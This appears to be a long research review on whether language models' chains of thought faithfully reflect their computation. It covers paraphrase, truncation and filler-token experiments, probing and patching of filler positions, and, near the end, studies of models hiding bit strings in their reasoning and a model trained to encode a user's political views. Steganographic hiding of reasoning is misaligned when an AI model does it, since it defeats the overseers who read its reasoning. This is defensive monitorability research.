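The 2023 result was reasonable evidence that most of this assistant's gain on algebra questions did not depend on wording that a light paraphrase destroys. It was weak evidence about later reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to deliberate at length before they answer, because this assistant's reasoning was four sentences long, which leaves little room for a hidden code, and its training had not focused on making that reasoning useful.

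### Do the tests agree with one another?

In Lanham and colleagues' data, the early-answering and added-mistakes tests rank the eight question sets in the same order, except that MMLU and HellaSwag change places. The two tests disagree more in a companion paper from the same year. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary chains of thought with two ways of splitting a question into smaller ones. For example, the question of whether one band formed before another can be split into questions about when each band formed. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes all the smaller questions and answers in a single text. In factored decomposition, it answers each smaller question separately, without access to the original question.

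They used 1,200 questions and calculated a truncation score much like the one above, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Kind of reasoning | Accuracy (%) | Truncation score | Answers changed by a mistake (%) | Accuracy lost when a user suggests a wrong answer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 86.0 | 10.8 | 9.6 | 21.3 |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6 | 11.7 | 28.7 | 29.1 |
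| Factored decomposition | 81.8 | 20.5 | 33.6 | 9.2 |

All three measures favour factored decomposition, but they disagree about decomposition in a single text. The model's answers appear to depend on this reasoning three times as much as on ordinary reasoning when the researchers add mistakes, but hardly more when they cut it short. Decomposition in a single text also does worst when a user suggests a wrong answer, an influence that the reasoning never mentioned. One plausible explanation for the difference between adding mistakes and cutting is that a list of short questions and answers has little redundancy, so an error such as a wrong date carries through to the conclusion, while the model can fall back on what it knows if the date is missing.

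In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to check whether faithfulness tests agree. If two tests measure the same property, a model that learns to do better on one should also improve on the other. They sampled many chains of thought for each question, scored them with one test, and trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one. Then they ran the other tests. They used three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and their tests included early answering, added mistakes, paraphrasing and a filler test that replaces the reasoning with dots.

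Training on one of these four tests improved the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. Unrelated tests would give about 36, so the tests are related, but not closely enough for one to replace another. The changes were small, typically averaging 0.01 or 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The paraphrase test agreed least with the other three. When Sun and colleagues trained a model to respond more to added mistakes, its answers became less stable under paraphrase in 8 of 12 cases. They point out that a model does well on the paraphrase test by keeping its answer and on the other three by changing it. Some conflict is therefore to be expected, because a model that relies more on its written reasoning may react more to any edit, including one that preserves the meaning. A fall in the paraphrase score after such training is weak evidence that the model has developed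 a code.

In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026), early answering gave different results from the other tests. The study gave four models the same exam questions in eight languages. Models have seen far less text in Yoruba or Swahili than in English, so they should recall fewer facts in those languages and depend more on their written reasoning. Adding mistakes to the reasoning confirmed this for knowledge questions. Changing one word shifted the probability of the answer for 4% of these questions in English and 35% in Yoruba. Paraphrasing and the filler test showed the same trend. Early answering showed no reliable trend on knowledge questions, and on mathematics and logic it showed that models depended less on their reasoning in languages they know less well. Longer reasoning in those languages did not explain the difference.

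The researchers had a reason to expect this trend, so it is some evidence that three of the tests respond to something real. But the Yoruba end of the trend is less reliable, because the models produced usable reasoning and an answer for only 35% of the Yoruba questions, compared with 97% of the English ones.

Some of the disagreement may come from researchers using one name for different procedures, so two scores with the same name may not be comparable. For early answering, *CASE* (2026) cuts the reasoning after every sentence, as Lanham and colleagues did, while Resck and colleagues keep only the first third. For added mistakes, Lanham and colleagues let the model continue after the error, while Resck and colleagues replace one word with its opposite and leave everything else in place, including any later sentence that reveals the answer.

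### Paraphrase as damage

Resck and colleagues interpret the paraphrase test in the opposite way from Lanham and colleagues. A separate model reworded the first three quarters of each chain, and the original model wrote the rest. Paraphrasing changed 16% of the answers, while adding mistakes changed 8%. On Lanham and colleagues' interpretation, so many changes would suggest that the models depend on wording. Resck and colleagues instead count their paraphrases as corruption because, they argue, the paraphrases alter too much of the text.

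They support this with a similarity score, which was between 0.68 and 0.82 for typical paraphrases and at least 0.99 for added mistakes. But the score counts matching characters, so even an accurate paraphrase would get a low score. The paraphrases' lower scores show that the wording changed a lot, as the instructions required, but not that any meaning was lost.

The comparison with added mistakes is also uneven. After a paraphrase, the model rewrites the last quarter of the chain, and the new wording can lead it to a different ending even when the meaning is unchanged. After an added mistake, the original ending stays in place and supports the original answer. The 16% could come from lost content, the new ending, a code or some mixture of these. To separate them, a researcher would need to check whether each paraphrase keeps the original meaning, and also have the model rewrite the last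 quarter after the original, unparaphrased beginning.

### Choosing a formula

For every edit, Resck and colleagues calculated the drop in the original answer's probability, $z-z'$, and the drop in its log probability, $\log z-\log z'$, where $z$ and $z'$ are the probabilities before and after the edit. They also recorded whether the model's top answer changed.

The two kinds of drop give almost the same ranking of cases, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 1.00. Changes of answer correlate less strongly with the drops, at 0.48 for added mistakes and 0.64 for paraphrasing, because most drops are too small to change the top answer.

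Formulas that agree on ranking can still lead to different conclusions when their results are averaged, because a few very large values can dominate the logarithmic score. Resck and colleagues tested whether the trend across languages was stronger for knowledge questions than for mathematics and logic. With paraphrasing, the logarithmic score showed a clear difference, but the plain drop and the changes of answer showed almost none. Across the 12 combinations of four edits and three formulas, the difference was in the expected direction in 11 and statistically significant in seven.

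Comparing models raises a further problem, since some are more confident than others to begin with. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, start from the model's raw scores for possible answers, before it converts them into probabilities. Let $m$ be the lead of the correct answer over its strongest rival with the original reasoning, and $m'$ the lead after the researchers corrupt a step. Their measure is equivalent to

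$$100\times\frac{m-m'}{|m|}$$

They first divide both leads by a constant that reflects how widely the model's raw scores vary, but the constant cancels out, so only the division by $|m|$ makes models comparable.

The measure can be negative, and for Google's Gemma 2 on a set of logic puzzles it was −52.5%. The model solved 99% of the puzzles, and the correct answer's lead grew by about half when the model's reasoning was corrupted. A count of changed answers would not have shown this. Ye and colleagues conclude that the reasoning distracted the model from an answer it had already worked out. But they also removed everything after the corrupted step, and removing that text may have helped more than the error did.

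### Where in a long chain the edit falls

Lanham and colleagues averaged their results over every position in chains of about four sentences. In long reasoning, the position of an edit can matter more than the number of edits. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) examines solutions that gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI reasoning model, wrote to competition mathematics problems. The researchers found the point at which the model appeared to have settled on its answer, then changed a random fifth of the numbers either before or after that point, each by at most five.

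Altering the earlier numbers left the answer unchanged in 61% of runs, while altering the later ones left it unchanged in 95%. The model often appears to doubt and recheck its result in the later text, but little of that text seems necessary for the answer. These results don't show that the model ignores the later text, since it may not need the later numbers if it can find the answer in the unaltered earlier text.

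If a chain ends with a long stretch of checking that hardly matters, an average over the whole chain could be close to zero even if the model depended heavily on its earlier reasoning.

### Comparison with other measures of faithfulness

Even if the tests agreed, that would not show that they are right. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) built cases in which they knew which explanation was faithful. They gave two copies of a model different false facts, for example that the singer Rihanna is a researcher in the first copy and a lawyer in the second. Both copies output that she is not a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful to the first copy but not the second, so a good test should score it higher for the first.

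All seven measures that Zaman and Srivastava examined, including Lanham and colleagues' tests, often did no better than choosing at random, which would be right half the time. Scores based on the size of a change did better than yes-or-no scores.

This is a serious result, but it applies mainly to short explanations. The researchers wrote most of the explanations to fit the planted facts, and a model that already has such a fact does not need to reread it before answering, so editing the explanation may have no effect even when the explanation is true. The tests could still work for a long calculation that the model cannot do without writing it down.

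*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), a later paper by the same two researchers, examines a popular measure that does not edit the reasoning. The question comes with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B and its reasoning does not mention the hint, the reasoning is usually called unfaithful. For three small models, this happened in at least 80% of cases, whatever the hint or question set.

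Other tests of the same reasoning often gave different results. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with three dots, the model abandoned the hinted answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. With larger models, the figure reached 72%. The two results are compatible because a model's answer can depend on its reasoning even when that reasoning leaves out something else that influenced the answer.

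A further experiment bears directly on hidden dependencies. Zaman and Srivastava took reasoning $c_h$ that the model had written with the hint and gave it to the model with the original question $x$, which had no hint. They compared the probability of the hinted answer with its probability after the ordinary reasoning $c$:

$$\text{indirect effect}=\mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)\big]$$

With the professor's hint, the effect was reliably different from zero for all three small models on every question set, so the reasoning carried some of the hint's influence without mentioning the hint. The reasoning may simply argue for B in plain words, in which case a reader would see the argument but not why the model made it. Rewording $c_h$ before giving it to the model would help distinguish a plain argument from a code, because a plain argument should still influence the answer after rewording.

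The program that judged whether reasoning mentioned a hint was unreliable. It detected only 31% of the mentions that the researchers found by hand, and 36% of the mentions it reported were real. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the comparison with the other tests on reasoning that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

Sun and colleagues compared the text edits with a test in which they trained a model to forget the content of one reasoning step, then checked whether its answer changed. Training on a text-based test improved the result of this forgetting test in 40 of 48 cases, so the two approaches are related. The forgetting test took about 20 minutes per question, compared with a few hundredths of a second for early answering and about five seconds for paraphrasing. It also measures something slightly different, because a model may know a fact and use it without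 reading it in the text. Forgetting the fact would then change the answer even if deleting the sentence would not.

Tests can also be compared with human judgement. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful, discussing their disagreements and discarding cases they could not settle. The experts looked for visible signs, such as skipped steps or arguments that seem to start from the answer. These labels can help evaluate a test for post-hoc reasoning, but they are a poor standard for encoded reasoning, because a chain with a working code could read like an ordinary argument and the experts would have no reason to mark it as unfaithful.

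## 2023 to 2026: replacing reasoning with filler text

To test whether the extra room to compute is enough to help a model, researchers replace its reasoning with filler tokens, such as dots or counting, that are the same for every question and so carry no message about it. The usual measure is

$$\text{filler gain}=\text{accuracy with filler}-\text{accuracy with an immediate answer}$$

If filler text improves a model's performance, that performance has a hidden dependency on the filler. The obvious explanation is that filler gives the model extra computation, but a row of dots could also help by changing how the model processes the rest of the prompt. In most of these tests, the researchers supply the filler themselves, so they learn what a model can do with meaningless text but not whether it would write such text unprompted.

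### No gain from dots in 2023

Lanham and colleagues replaced each chain of thought with a string of dots. They varied the string's length in steps of five tokens, from zero up to the longest of the 100 chains for that question. The dots did not raise accuracy on any of the eight question sets. On TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, longer strings lowered it slightly, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such text in training. As with paraphrasing, the AQuA result is the most informative, because AQuA was the only set on which real reasoning helped much.

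Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 write unrelated text such as "a b c d e" before answering, which did not help them. A comment on the post argued that filler should always be neutral or harmful, because text that is meaningless for every task cannot provide information about any of them. The text itself provides no such information, but the argument leaves out whatever the model computes while processing it.

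### A small model that learned to use dots

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a model with 34 million parameters on a puzzle chosen to suit filler. The model receives a list of short numbers $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and has to decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, keeping only the last digit of each sum:

$$\exists\, i,j,k\ \text{(all different)}:\quad x_i+x_j+x_k\equiv 0 \pmod{10}$$

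In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three numbers qualify because their first digits (1 + 7 + 2) and their second digits (0 + 3 + 7) each add up to 10.

A list of 12 numbers has 220 possible triples, but a single layer of attention (the mechanism that carries information from earlier token positions to later ones) only compares positions in pairs. The model can get around this limit by using each dot to add one pair of numbers in one layer and look for a matching third number in the next. At the answer position, it then only has to check whether it found a match at any dot.

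With six numbers, the model could learn the puzzle with or without dots. With 12, it reached 100% accuracy with dots and 66% without, which was close to guessing, even though the version without dots trained five times as long. To check that the model was using the dots, Pfau and colleagues froze all of a trained model except its last attention layer and retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose as the layer was given more dots, reaching 98% with 60% of the original number. On an easier puzzle that needs no dots, 2% was enough for a perfect score.

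The model learned to use the dots only from a particular kind of training data. Half of the examples contained dots, and the other half showed the sum of every pair, a calculation in which no step depends on another. A model trained on dots alone did no better than one without dots. In eight of nine runs, examples in which later steps depended on earlier results did not help either. Human reasoning mostly has such dependent steps, so Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler.

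They also worked out that, in principle, filler dots add no depth to the computation, however many there are, but can help with problems that require checking many combinations at once. For a statement with $k$ nested conditions of the form "there is a number such that", about $n^k$ dots are enough to give each combination its own position.

### Gains without special training

Some large models released since then benefit from filler, although nobody trained them to use it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave models ten worked examples and a mathematics problem, followed by the numbers from 1 to 300, and told them to answer immediately. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of 907 fairly easy competition problems without the numbers and 51.0% with them. On generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations, adding the numbers from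 1 to 100 raised its accuracy from 46.8% to 58.7%. Dots and dummy Latin text worked about as well as numbers on the competition problems. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gained nothing in the same test, which suggests that the change since 2023 has more to do with the models than with the prompts.

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested models on questions that chain facts together. In one, the model must give the day of the month on which a Nobel laureate in physics was born, where the year of the prize is 1900 plus the atomic number of iodine. The model has to recall the atomic number, then the winner, then the birthday, without writing out its reasoning. Counting to 300 raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step ones. Claude Opus 4 improved from 17% to 31% on two-step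 questions, but only from 5% to 7% on three-step ones.

The Gemini figures are less certain than the Claude ones because users cannot switch off Gemini's reasoning. Greenblatt instead wrote the start of Gemini's reply and marked any reply that came back with reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the service reporting it. This scoring can also make filler appear to lower accuracy when it only makes the model reason more often. That may be why Gemini 3 Pro's measured accuracy on generated arithmetic fell from 53.2% to 31.8% with counting as the filler.

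It is a little surprising that filler helps with a chain of facts, since each step depends on the result of the one before. Possibly these models have enough layers for three lookups but often fail to complete them at a single position, and more positions give them more chances.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models with up to 17 types of filler, including counting, prime numbers, animal names and random symbols. Every setting within a task used the same 1,000 problems. The paper reports gains of up to 13 percentage points. The table shows its results for counting to 100 after ten worked examples. It covers the ten models whose answers the researchers could start with "Answer:" to prevent written reasoning.

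| Model | Arithmetic, no filler (%) | Arithmetic, counting (%) | 4-digit multiplication, no filler (%) | 4-digit multiplication, counting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 | 22.8 | 92.0 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 | 16.0 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
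| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4 | 12.6 | 31.5 | 35.8 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

An eleventh model, Claude Opus 4.6, appeared to gain 30 points on arithmetic, but much of that gain is probably an artefact. Baherwani and colleagues could not start its answers for it, and when they asked it to write the counting itself, it reasoned in about 90% of its outputs. They discarded those outputs, and the rest were probably for easier problems. This effect can be large. When Opus 4.5 was free to reason, it did so in 61% of outputs and scored 67.4% on the rest. It scored 57.0% when the researchers prevented it from reasoning.

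Deliberately training models to use filler has been less successful. Baherwani and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-235B to multiply after writing filler. It got better at multiplication, but over 10,000 problems it then scored 73.6% with filler and 73.2% without, which is no real difference. Training it to imitate filler written by Opus 4.5 did not produce a gain either. The filler tokens are the same for every problem, so imitating them doesn't show a model whatever Opus 4.5 computes while processing them.

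### Why the gains come and go

Filler seems to help most when a model can solve some of the problems but not nearly all of them. When Baherwani and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-397B on their own computers, it solved 0.9% of the arithmetic problems, and none of the 17 types of filler made a difference. GPT-5.5 already solved 99.8% without filler. A benchmark that is much too hard or too easy for a model will therefore show no effect, even if filler helps the model on other problems.

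Whether filler helps also depends on the kind of problem. Many exam questions test whether a model knows a fact, and extra computation cannot supply a fact it never learned. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) tried filler on general-knowledge and school science questions without worked examples. Adding up to 256 tokens of spaces changed the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B by less than 0.3 points. Beyond about 1,000 tokens, accuracy eventually fell roughly to chance for most of the models they tested at those lengths.

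Jang and colleagues' smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, did gain from filler. Adding 64 spaces raised its accuracy on the science questions from 42.7% to 53.0%. They think the extra positions make up for the model's small size, but this is hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's finding that weaker models gain less. The gain could also come from how they scored answers. They took the most probable option letter as the model's answer, so if the model tended to favour one letter and the spaces weakened that tendency, accuracy would rise without any extra computation about the question.

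They also tested saved copies of the 13-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 from different points in its training. Adding 64 line breaks lowered its accuracy on the science questions through most of its initial training and helped slightly only near the end. After the model was trained further to follow instructions, the line breaks raised its accuracy by about one point. This fits the view that models need a lot of training before they can use filler, though the effect is small.

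Repeating the prompt helps more reliably than adding filler. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested seven models on ten benchmark configurations and asked them not to reason. Stating the whole prompt twice significantly improved accuracy in 47 of the 70 model-benchmark combinations and lowered it in none. Padding the prompt with periods to the same length did not help.

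The difference arises because a language model processes text in one direction. If a list of names comes before a question about it, the model processes the names before it reaches the question. When the prompt is repeated, the model can use the question while processing the second copy of the names. On a task that asked for the 25th name in a list of 50, repetition raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 21% to 97%. A repeated question is readable text about the problem, so it isn't strictly filler, and a gain from it is weaker evidence of hidden computation. In Greenblatt's tests on competition problems, Qwen3-235B gained 4.2 points from repetition and about one point from counting, though the gain from counting was within the range of chance.

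Worked examples can change whether a type of filler helps or harms accuracy. For Qwen3-235B, the types that lowered multiplication accuracy the most without worked examples, such as random numbers and the digits of pi, were among the best with ten. At one filler length, 13 of the 17 types lowered accuracy without examples, while all 17 raised it with two, ten or twenty. The examples also contained filler, so they showed the model that an answer should follow it.

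Some losses clearly occur because the model stops following the answer format. With ten examples, Qwen3.5-397B, run on the researchers' own computers, solved 90.6% of the multiplication problems. Adding animal names or colours as filler reduced its accuracy to near zero, because the model produced very long outputs instead of short answers. The filler didn't add anything the model needed or remove anything from the question, so this is an extreme case of the off-distribution problem.

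A model can also appear to depend on its reasoning when it depends only on the format of the response. In another experiment, Baherwani and colleagues trained a model to answer two questions in one response. Deleting its reasoning about the first question lowered accuracy on the second from 96.5% to 94.4%. Replacing that reasoning with a single random token restored accuracy completely, so the model needed some token in that position but not the reasoning itself.

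Finally, researchers who try many types of filler will find one that seems to help just by chance. With 1,000 problems, the best of 17 useless types could easily appear to gain two or three points. The effects of ten points or more in Opus 4.5 are much larger than that, but several of the smaller effects are not.

### Is the model computing about the question?

An accuracy gain might come from announcing the filler rather than from the filler itself, if the announcement leads the model to treat the problem as one it ought to get right. Greenblatt tested this on Opus 4.5 by announcing 300 filler numbers in the prompt but leaving them out. Accuracy was 45.8%, about the same as without filler. Including the numbers but calling them distractors produced the full gain.

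Repeating the word "pause" after the question raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on multiplication from 71.8% to 80.7%. Putting the same filler before the question raised it to only 73.4%, an increase that could be chance. The model cannot use information from the question when it processes tokens that come before it, so this result suggests that filler helps only when it follows the question. However, moving the filler also changes the distance between the question and the answer.

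Yet filler before a question sometimes helps. In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) inserted a row of slashes before each question and found that six models improved on two sets of competition mathematics problems. Most gains were small, such as a rise from 72.3% to 74.6%. The test does not appear to have required immediate answers, so the slashes may have affected reasoning that the models then wrote.

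Their explanation does not involve any computation about the question at the slashes. When a token position reads from earlier ones, it takes a weighted average in which the weights add up to one. The slashes take some of that weight, which leaves less for the real text. Because they are all alike, they also push the average in a nearly constant direction:

$$\text{new output}=\lambda\cdot\text{old output}+\text{constant shift},\qquad \lambda<1$$

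Shi and colleagues found that adding slashes leaves fewer of the model's internal values close to zero. When they pushed near-zero values away from zero directly, without adding slashes, performance improved by a similar amount.

Baherwani and colleagues tested more directly whether a model computes at the filler positions. They masked Qwen3-235B so that these positions could not read anything before the filler, including the question. The answer position could still read both the question and the filler. On multiplication without worked examples, accuracy was 57.3% without filler, 60.9% with counting as filler, and 60.7% with counting and the mask. Nearly all of the gain remained even though the filler positions could not read the numbers being multiplied.

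This rules out the idea that the gain came from the model working on the multiplication at the filler positions. The counting must have helped in another way, perhaps by redistributing attention, as Shi and colleagues describe, or by changing the distance between the question and the answer. The same thing happened with random numbers as filler and ten worked examples, where accuracy was 64.3% without filler, 66.4% with it and 68.4% with the mask. But this model gains little from filler. Opus 4.5 gains much more, and its gain does seem to depend on the question coming first, though nobody outside Anthropic can apply such a mask to it.

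In other experiments, Qwen3-235B counted the variables in a short piece of code. Animal names as filler helped a lot, while Fibonacci numbers helped little. Fifty tokens of animal names followed by 50 of Fibonacci numbers kept most of the benefit of animal names alone, but the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone. Filler tokens can attend to earlier ones but not later ones, so the first half has more opportunity to influence the result.

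The researchers then used activation patching, which copies a model's internal state from one run into another. They ran the model with animal names and saved its state at every filler position in a given layer. Next they ran it with Fibonacci numbers, overwrote the state in that layer with the saved one, and measured how much of the difference in accuracy returned:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{patched}-\text{Fibonacci}}{\text{animals}-\text{Fibonacci}}$$

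In the 94-layer model, recovery was above 90% at the tested layers up to layer 30, fell to 40% at layer 60, and was slightly negative from layer 70 onwards. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit arises in early layers. However, high recovery there is almost guaranteed, because overwriting every filler position near the start of the network is nearly the same as replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animal names. The decline is more informative, because it suggests that the useful information from the filler has reached the answer position by about layer 70.

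They also used probing, which means training a simple classifier to predict something from a model's internal state. Given the average state over the filler positions, their classifier picked the right answer out of five in 70.0% of cases with animal names, 54.7% with Fibonacci numbers and 56.0% without filler (all at layer 75). So the states at the animal names contained information about the answer, but as with the messages that Lowe and colleagues studied, this doesn't show that anything used it.

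### Reading the values held at filler positions

The strongest evidence that models compute at filler positions comes from DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two open-weight models that Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied in *Reading Between the Dots*. They chose problems with a definite intermediate value. One type gives values for arbitrarily named variables, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and asks for 3da − 79, so the model has to find that da is 81 before it can reach 164. Filler raised accuracy on these problems from 31% to 61% in DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% in Kimi K2. The gains were smaller on questions that add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, where accuracy rose from 21% to 24% in DeepSeek V3 and from 27% to 36% in Kimi K2.

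In DeepSeek V3, the filler dots seemed to relay information from the question to the answer position. Without the dots, up to 15.8% of the answer position's attention went to the question. Adding them reduced this to 3% or 4% in the same layer, while 13% to 18% went to the dots, which in turn attended to the question.

Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to see what information was present at the dots. A model normally turns only the state of its last layer into probabilities for the next token, and the logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers. For questions that required adding two numerical facts, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

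Brauer and colleagues then checked whether the model used these values. For each token, a model stores numbers that it uses when processing later tokens. The researchers took two questions that add the same number to different facts, such as the ages at which two composers died, and copied the stored numbers at the dots from the first question to the second. On average, the first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidate answers to the second, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

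This is better evidence than the patching experiment with animal names, because the filler was the same in both runs and only the question differed, so whatever the copied numbers contained must have come from the question. Copying only the 12 positions where the first of the two numbers being added was readable produced 93% of the effect on the ranking. Copying the other 41 positions had much less effect.

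For the equation problems, the intermediate values appeared through the layers in the same order as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over the dots. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its reasoning, each value instead appeared just before the model wrote it down. This fits the theory that filler gives a model more room to compute but no additional depth, though Brauer and colleagues present this result only as a visual comparison on one task.

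They also tried to recover the hidden values without knowing them in advance. They applied the logit lens at every dot in the second half of the network, subtracted what was common to all questions, and added up the scores to get a list of 50 tokens. A separate language model, which did not see the question, then used the list to guess what the first model was working on. The best of these guessing models included the right values in its top two guesses for 82% to 94% of the problems the first model had solved.

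Part of that success comes from the judge's own knowledge. For DeepSeek V3 on the two-fact questions, the two numbers were at the top of the list in 35% of cases, and using the judge raised the success rate to 82%. When Brauer and colleagues replaced the two numbers on the list with random ones, the judge still scored 39%, presumably because the list also contained words such as the names of elements. The equation problems offer no such hints, and the judge added almost nothing there, but the intermediate value was already among the top two in 82% of cases. The method also detects only what the model's vocabulary can express, so it could miss a plan or intention that doesn't correspond to a particular word. Nobody has tried it on a model trained to evade it.

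A newer model, Kimi K2.5, also benefited from filler it wrote itself. Brauer and colleagues gave it worked examples and told it not to reason in words, and it complied in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equation problems rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens.

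## 2023 to 2026: paraphrasing reasoning and retraining on it

Unlike a string of dots, a chain of thought could carry a hidden message in its wording. Lanham and colleagues found no sign of this when they paraphrased reasoning in 2023, but they had not measured how much of a code their paraphrases would destroy. Later that year, Roger and Greenblatt worked on measuring this in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*.

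### How much hidden information survives a paraphrase

Roger and Greenblatt built the strongest hiding methods they could and tested a paraphraser against them. A program answered each question while hiding a random bit string in its answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a fairly weak OpenAI model, then rewrote the answer, and a decoder that knew the hiding method tried to recover the string. GPT-4 checked the quality of the answers against reference answers, because training would probably eliminate a method that made a model's answers noticeably worse. The questions were 256 general instructions and 254 algebra problems from AQuA.

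Their measure, capacity, is the average number of bits the decoder learns about the hidden string. If the string has $n$ bits and the decoder recovers it perfectly in a fraction $f$ of cases, they estimate

$$C=n+f\log_2 f+(1-f)\log_2(1-f)-(1-f)\log_2(2^n-1)$$

A decoder that guesses a four-bit string at random is right one time in sixteen, and its capacity is zero. Recovering a 30-bit string one time in ten gives a capacity of about 2.5 bits. The formula counts every imperfect recovery as a complete failure, so it underestimates capacity somewhat, but two other ways of estimating it gave similar results.

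Several methods hid multiple bits in an answer without making it noticeably worse. After paraphrasing, capacity was almost always below two bits per answer, and only the methods that damaged answers most got more than one bit through. Answers averaged about 750 to 1,300 characters, so Roger and Greenblatt report a capacity of at most 3 bits per kilobyte. Three bits can distinguish eight possibilities, and a kilobyte is roughly 170 words of English.

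That figure holds only if the paraphraser sees the question as well as the answer and keeps only what is relevant to the question, and if another model penalises answers that look suspicious. The penalty matters because a paraphraser that usually catches a long message still lets a lot of information through. If the decoder and the paraphraser each independently spot an $n$-bit message with probability $q$, the capacity is about $nq(1-q)$. With $n = 30$ and $q = 0.9$, that is 2.7 bits per answer.

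Paraphrasing lowered quality by about 8% on the general instructions but hardly at all on the algebra solutions. The algebra paraphrases also kept nearly all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the weaker model was not simply solving the problems again itself.

A weak paraphraser may be unable to think of a different example of an abstract idea, or to tell whether two steps in a computer program can safely be swapped, and either choice could hide a message. A stronger paraphraser would handle these better but might recognise the encoding and preserve it. The 3-bit figure also depends on how good the hiding methods used to produce it were. Roger and Greenblatt think theirs may be better than anything a language model could manage, since a program can use shared keys and long calculations, but they accept that a model with enough reinforcement learning might find a method that people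 would not think of.

At 3 bits per kilobyte, a 50-kilobyte chain of thought could hold 150 hidden bits, enough for several large numbers. Roger and Greenblatt therefore proposed paraphrasing the reasoning repeatedly as the model produces it, so that little hidden information is available for the next step.

In a separate experiment, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to use a code that let it work out a user's political views without openly writing out the calculation. The model agreed with the user 80% of the time, compared with 54% when it answered directly. A control model that wrote the same kind of text with random content in the code did no better than one that answered directly, so the gain came from the encoded information and not from the extra tokens. Even with deliberate training, two of the six runs failed to produce a model that used the code accurately.

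### Paraphrasing while the model reasons

The direct way to test a reasoning model by paraphrasing is to stop it after each paragraph, replace the paragraph with a paraphrase, and let it continue. The paraphrase would remove a code in the wording before the model could use it. If accuracy held up, that would be good evidence that the wording does not matter.

A fall in accuracy would be much harder to interpret. In 2025 Roger tried an exploratory version on a Claude model, and it seemed to distract the model. Asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, without paraphrasing them, lowered its accuracy by 7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

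A commenter on Roger's work thought a thorough version was still worth running, perhaps after training the model to tolerate repeated interruptions by a paraphraser. Roger noted that in practice it is not obvious where to split the text, since a paraphraser can do little with a single equation. He added that the model tends to pick up the style of the last paraphrase, so each new paragraph is already partly paraphrased before the paraphraser receives it. The text may then degrade for reasons unrelated to any hidden code.

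He suggested training a model on scratchpads (his word for the reasoning text) in which a random number of the opening blocks are paraphrased, so that the interrupted reasoning would resemble its training data. The drawback is that the model might also learn a paraphrased version of the code.

### Retraining on the paraphrases

Roger's main experiment avoids interrupting anything. It asks whether a new model can learn to reason equally well from paraphrased examples:

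1. He took 10,000 scratchpads in which an early version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved mathematics problems correctly.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased each one, following rules meant to standardise the style. Its choice of words had some randomness, so it would not always replace the same phrase in the same way.
3. Where a paraphrase was more than 25% longer or shorter than the original, he removed both. This affected about a tenth of the scratchpads.
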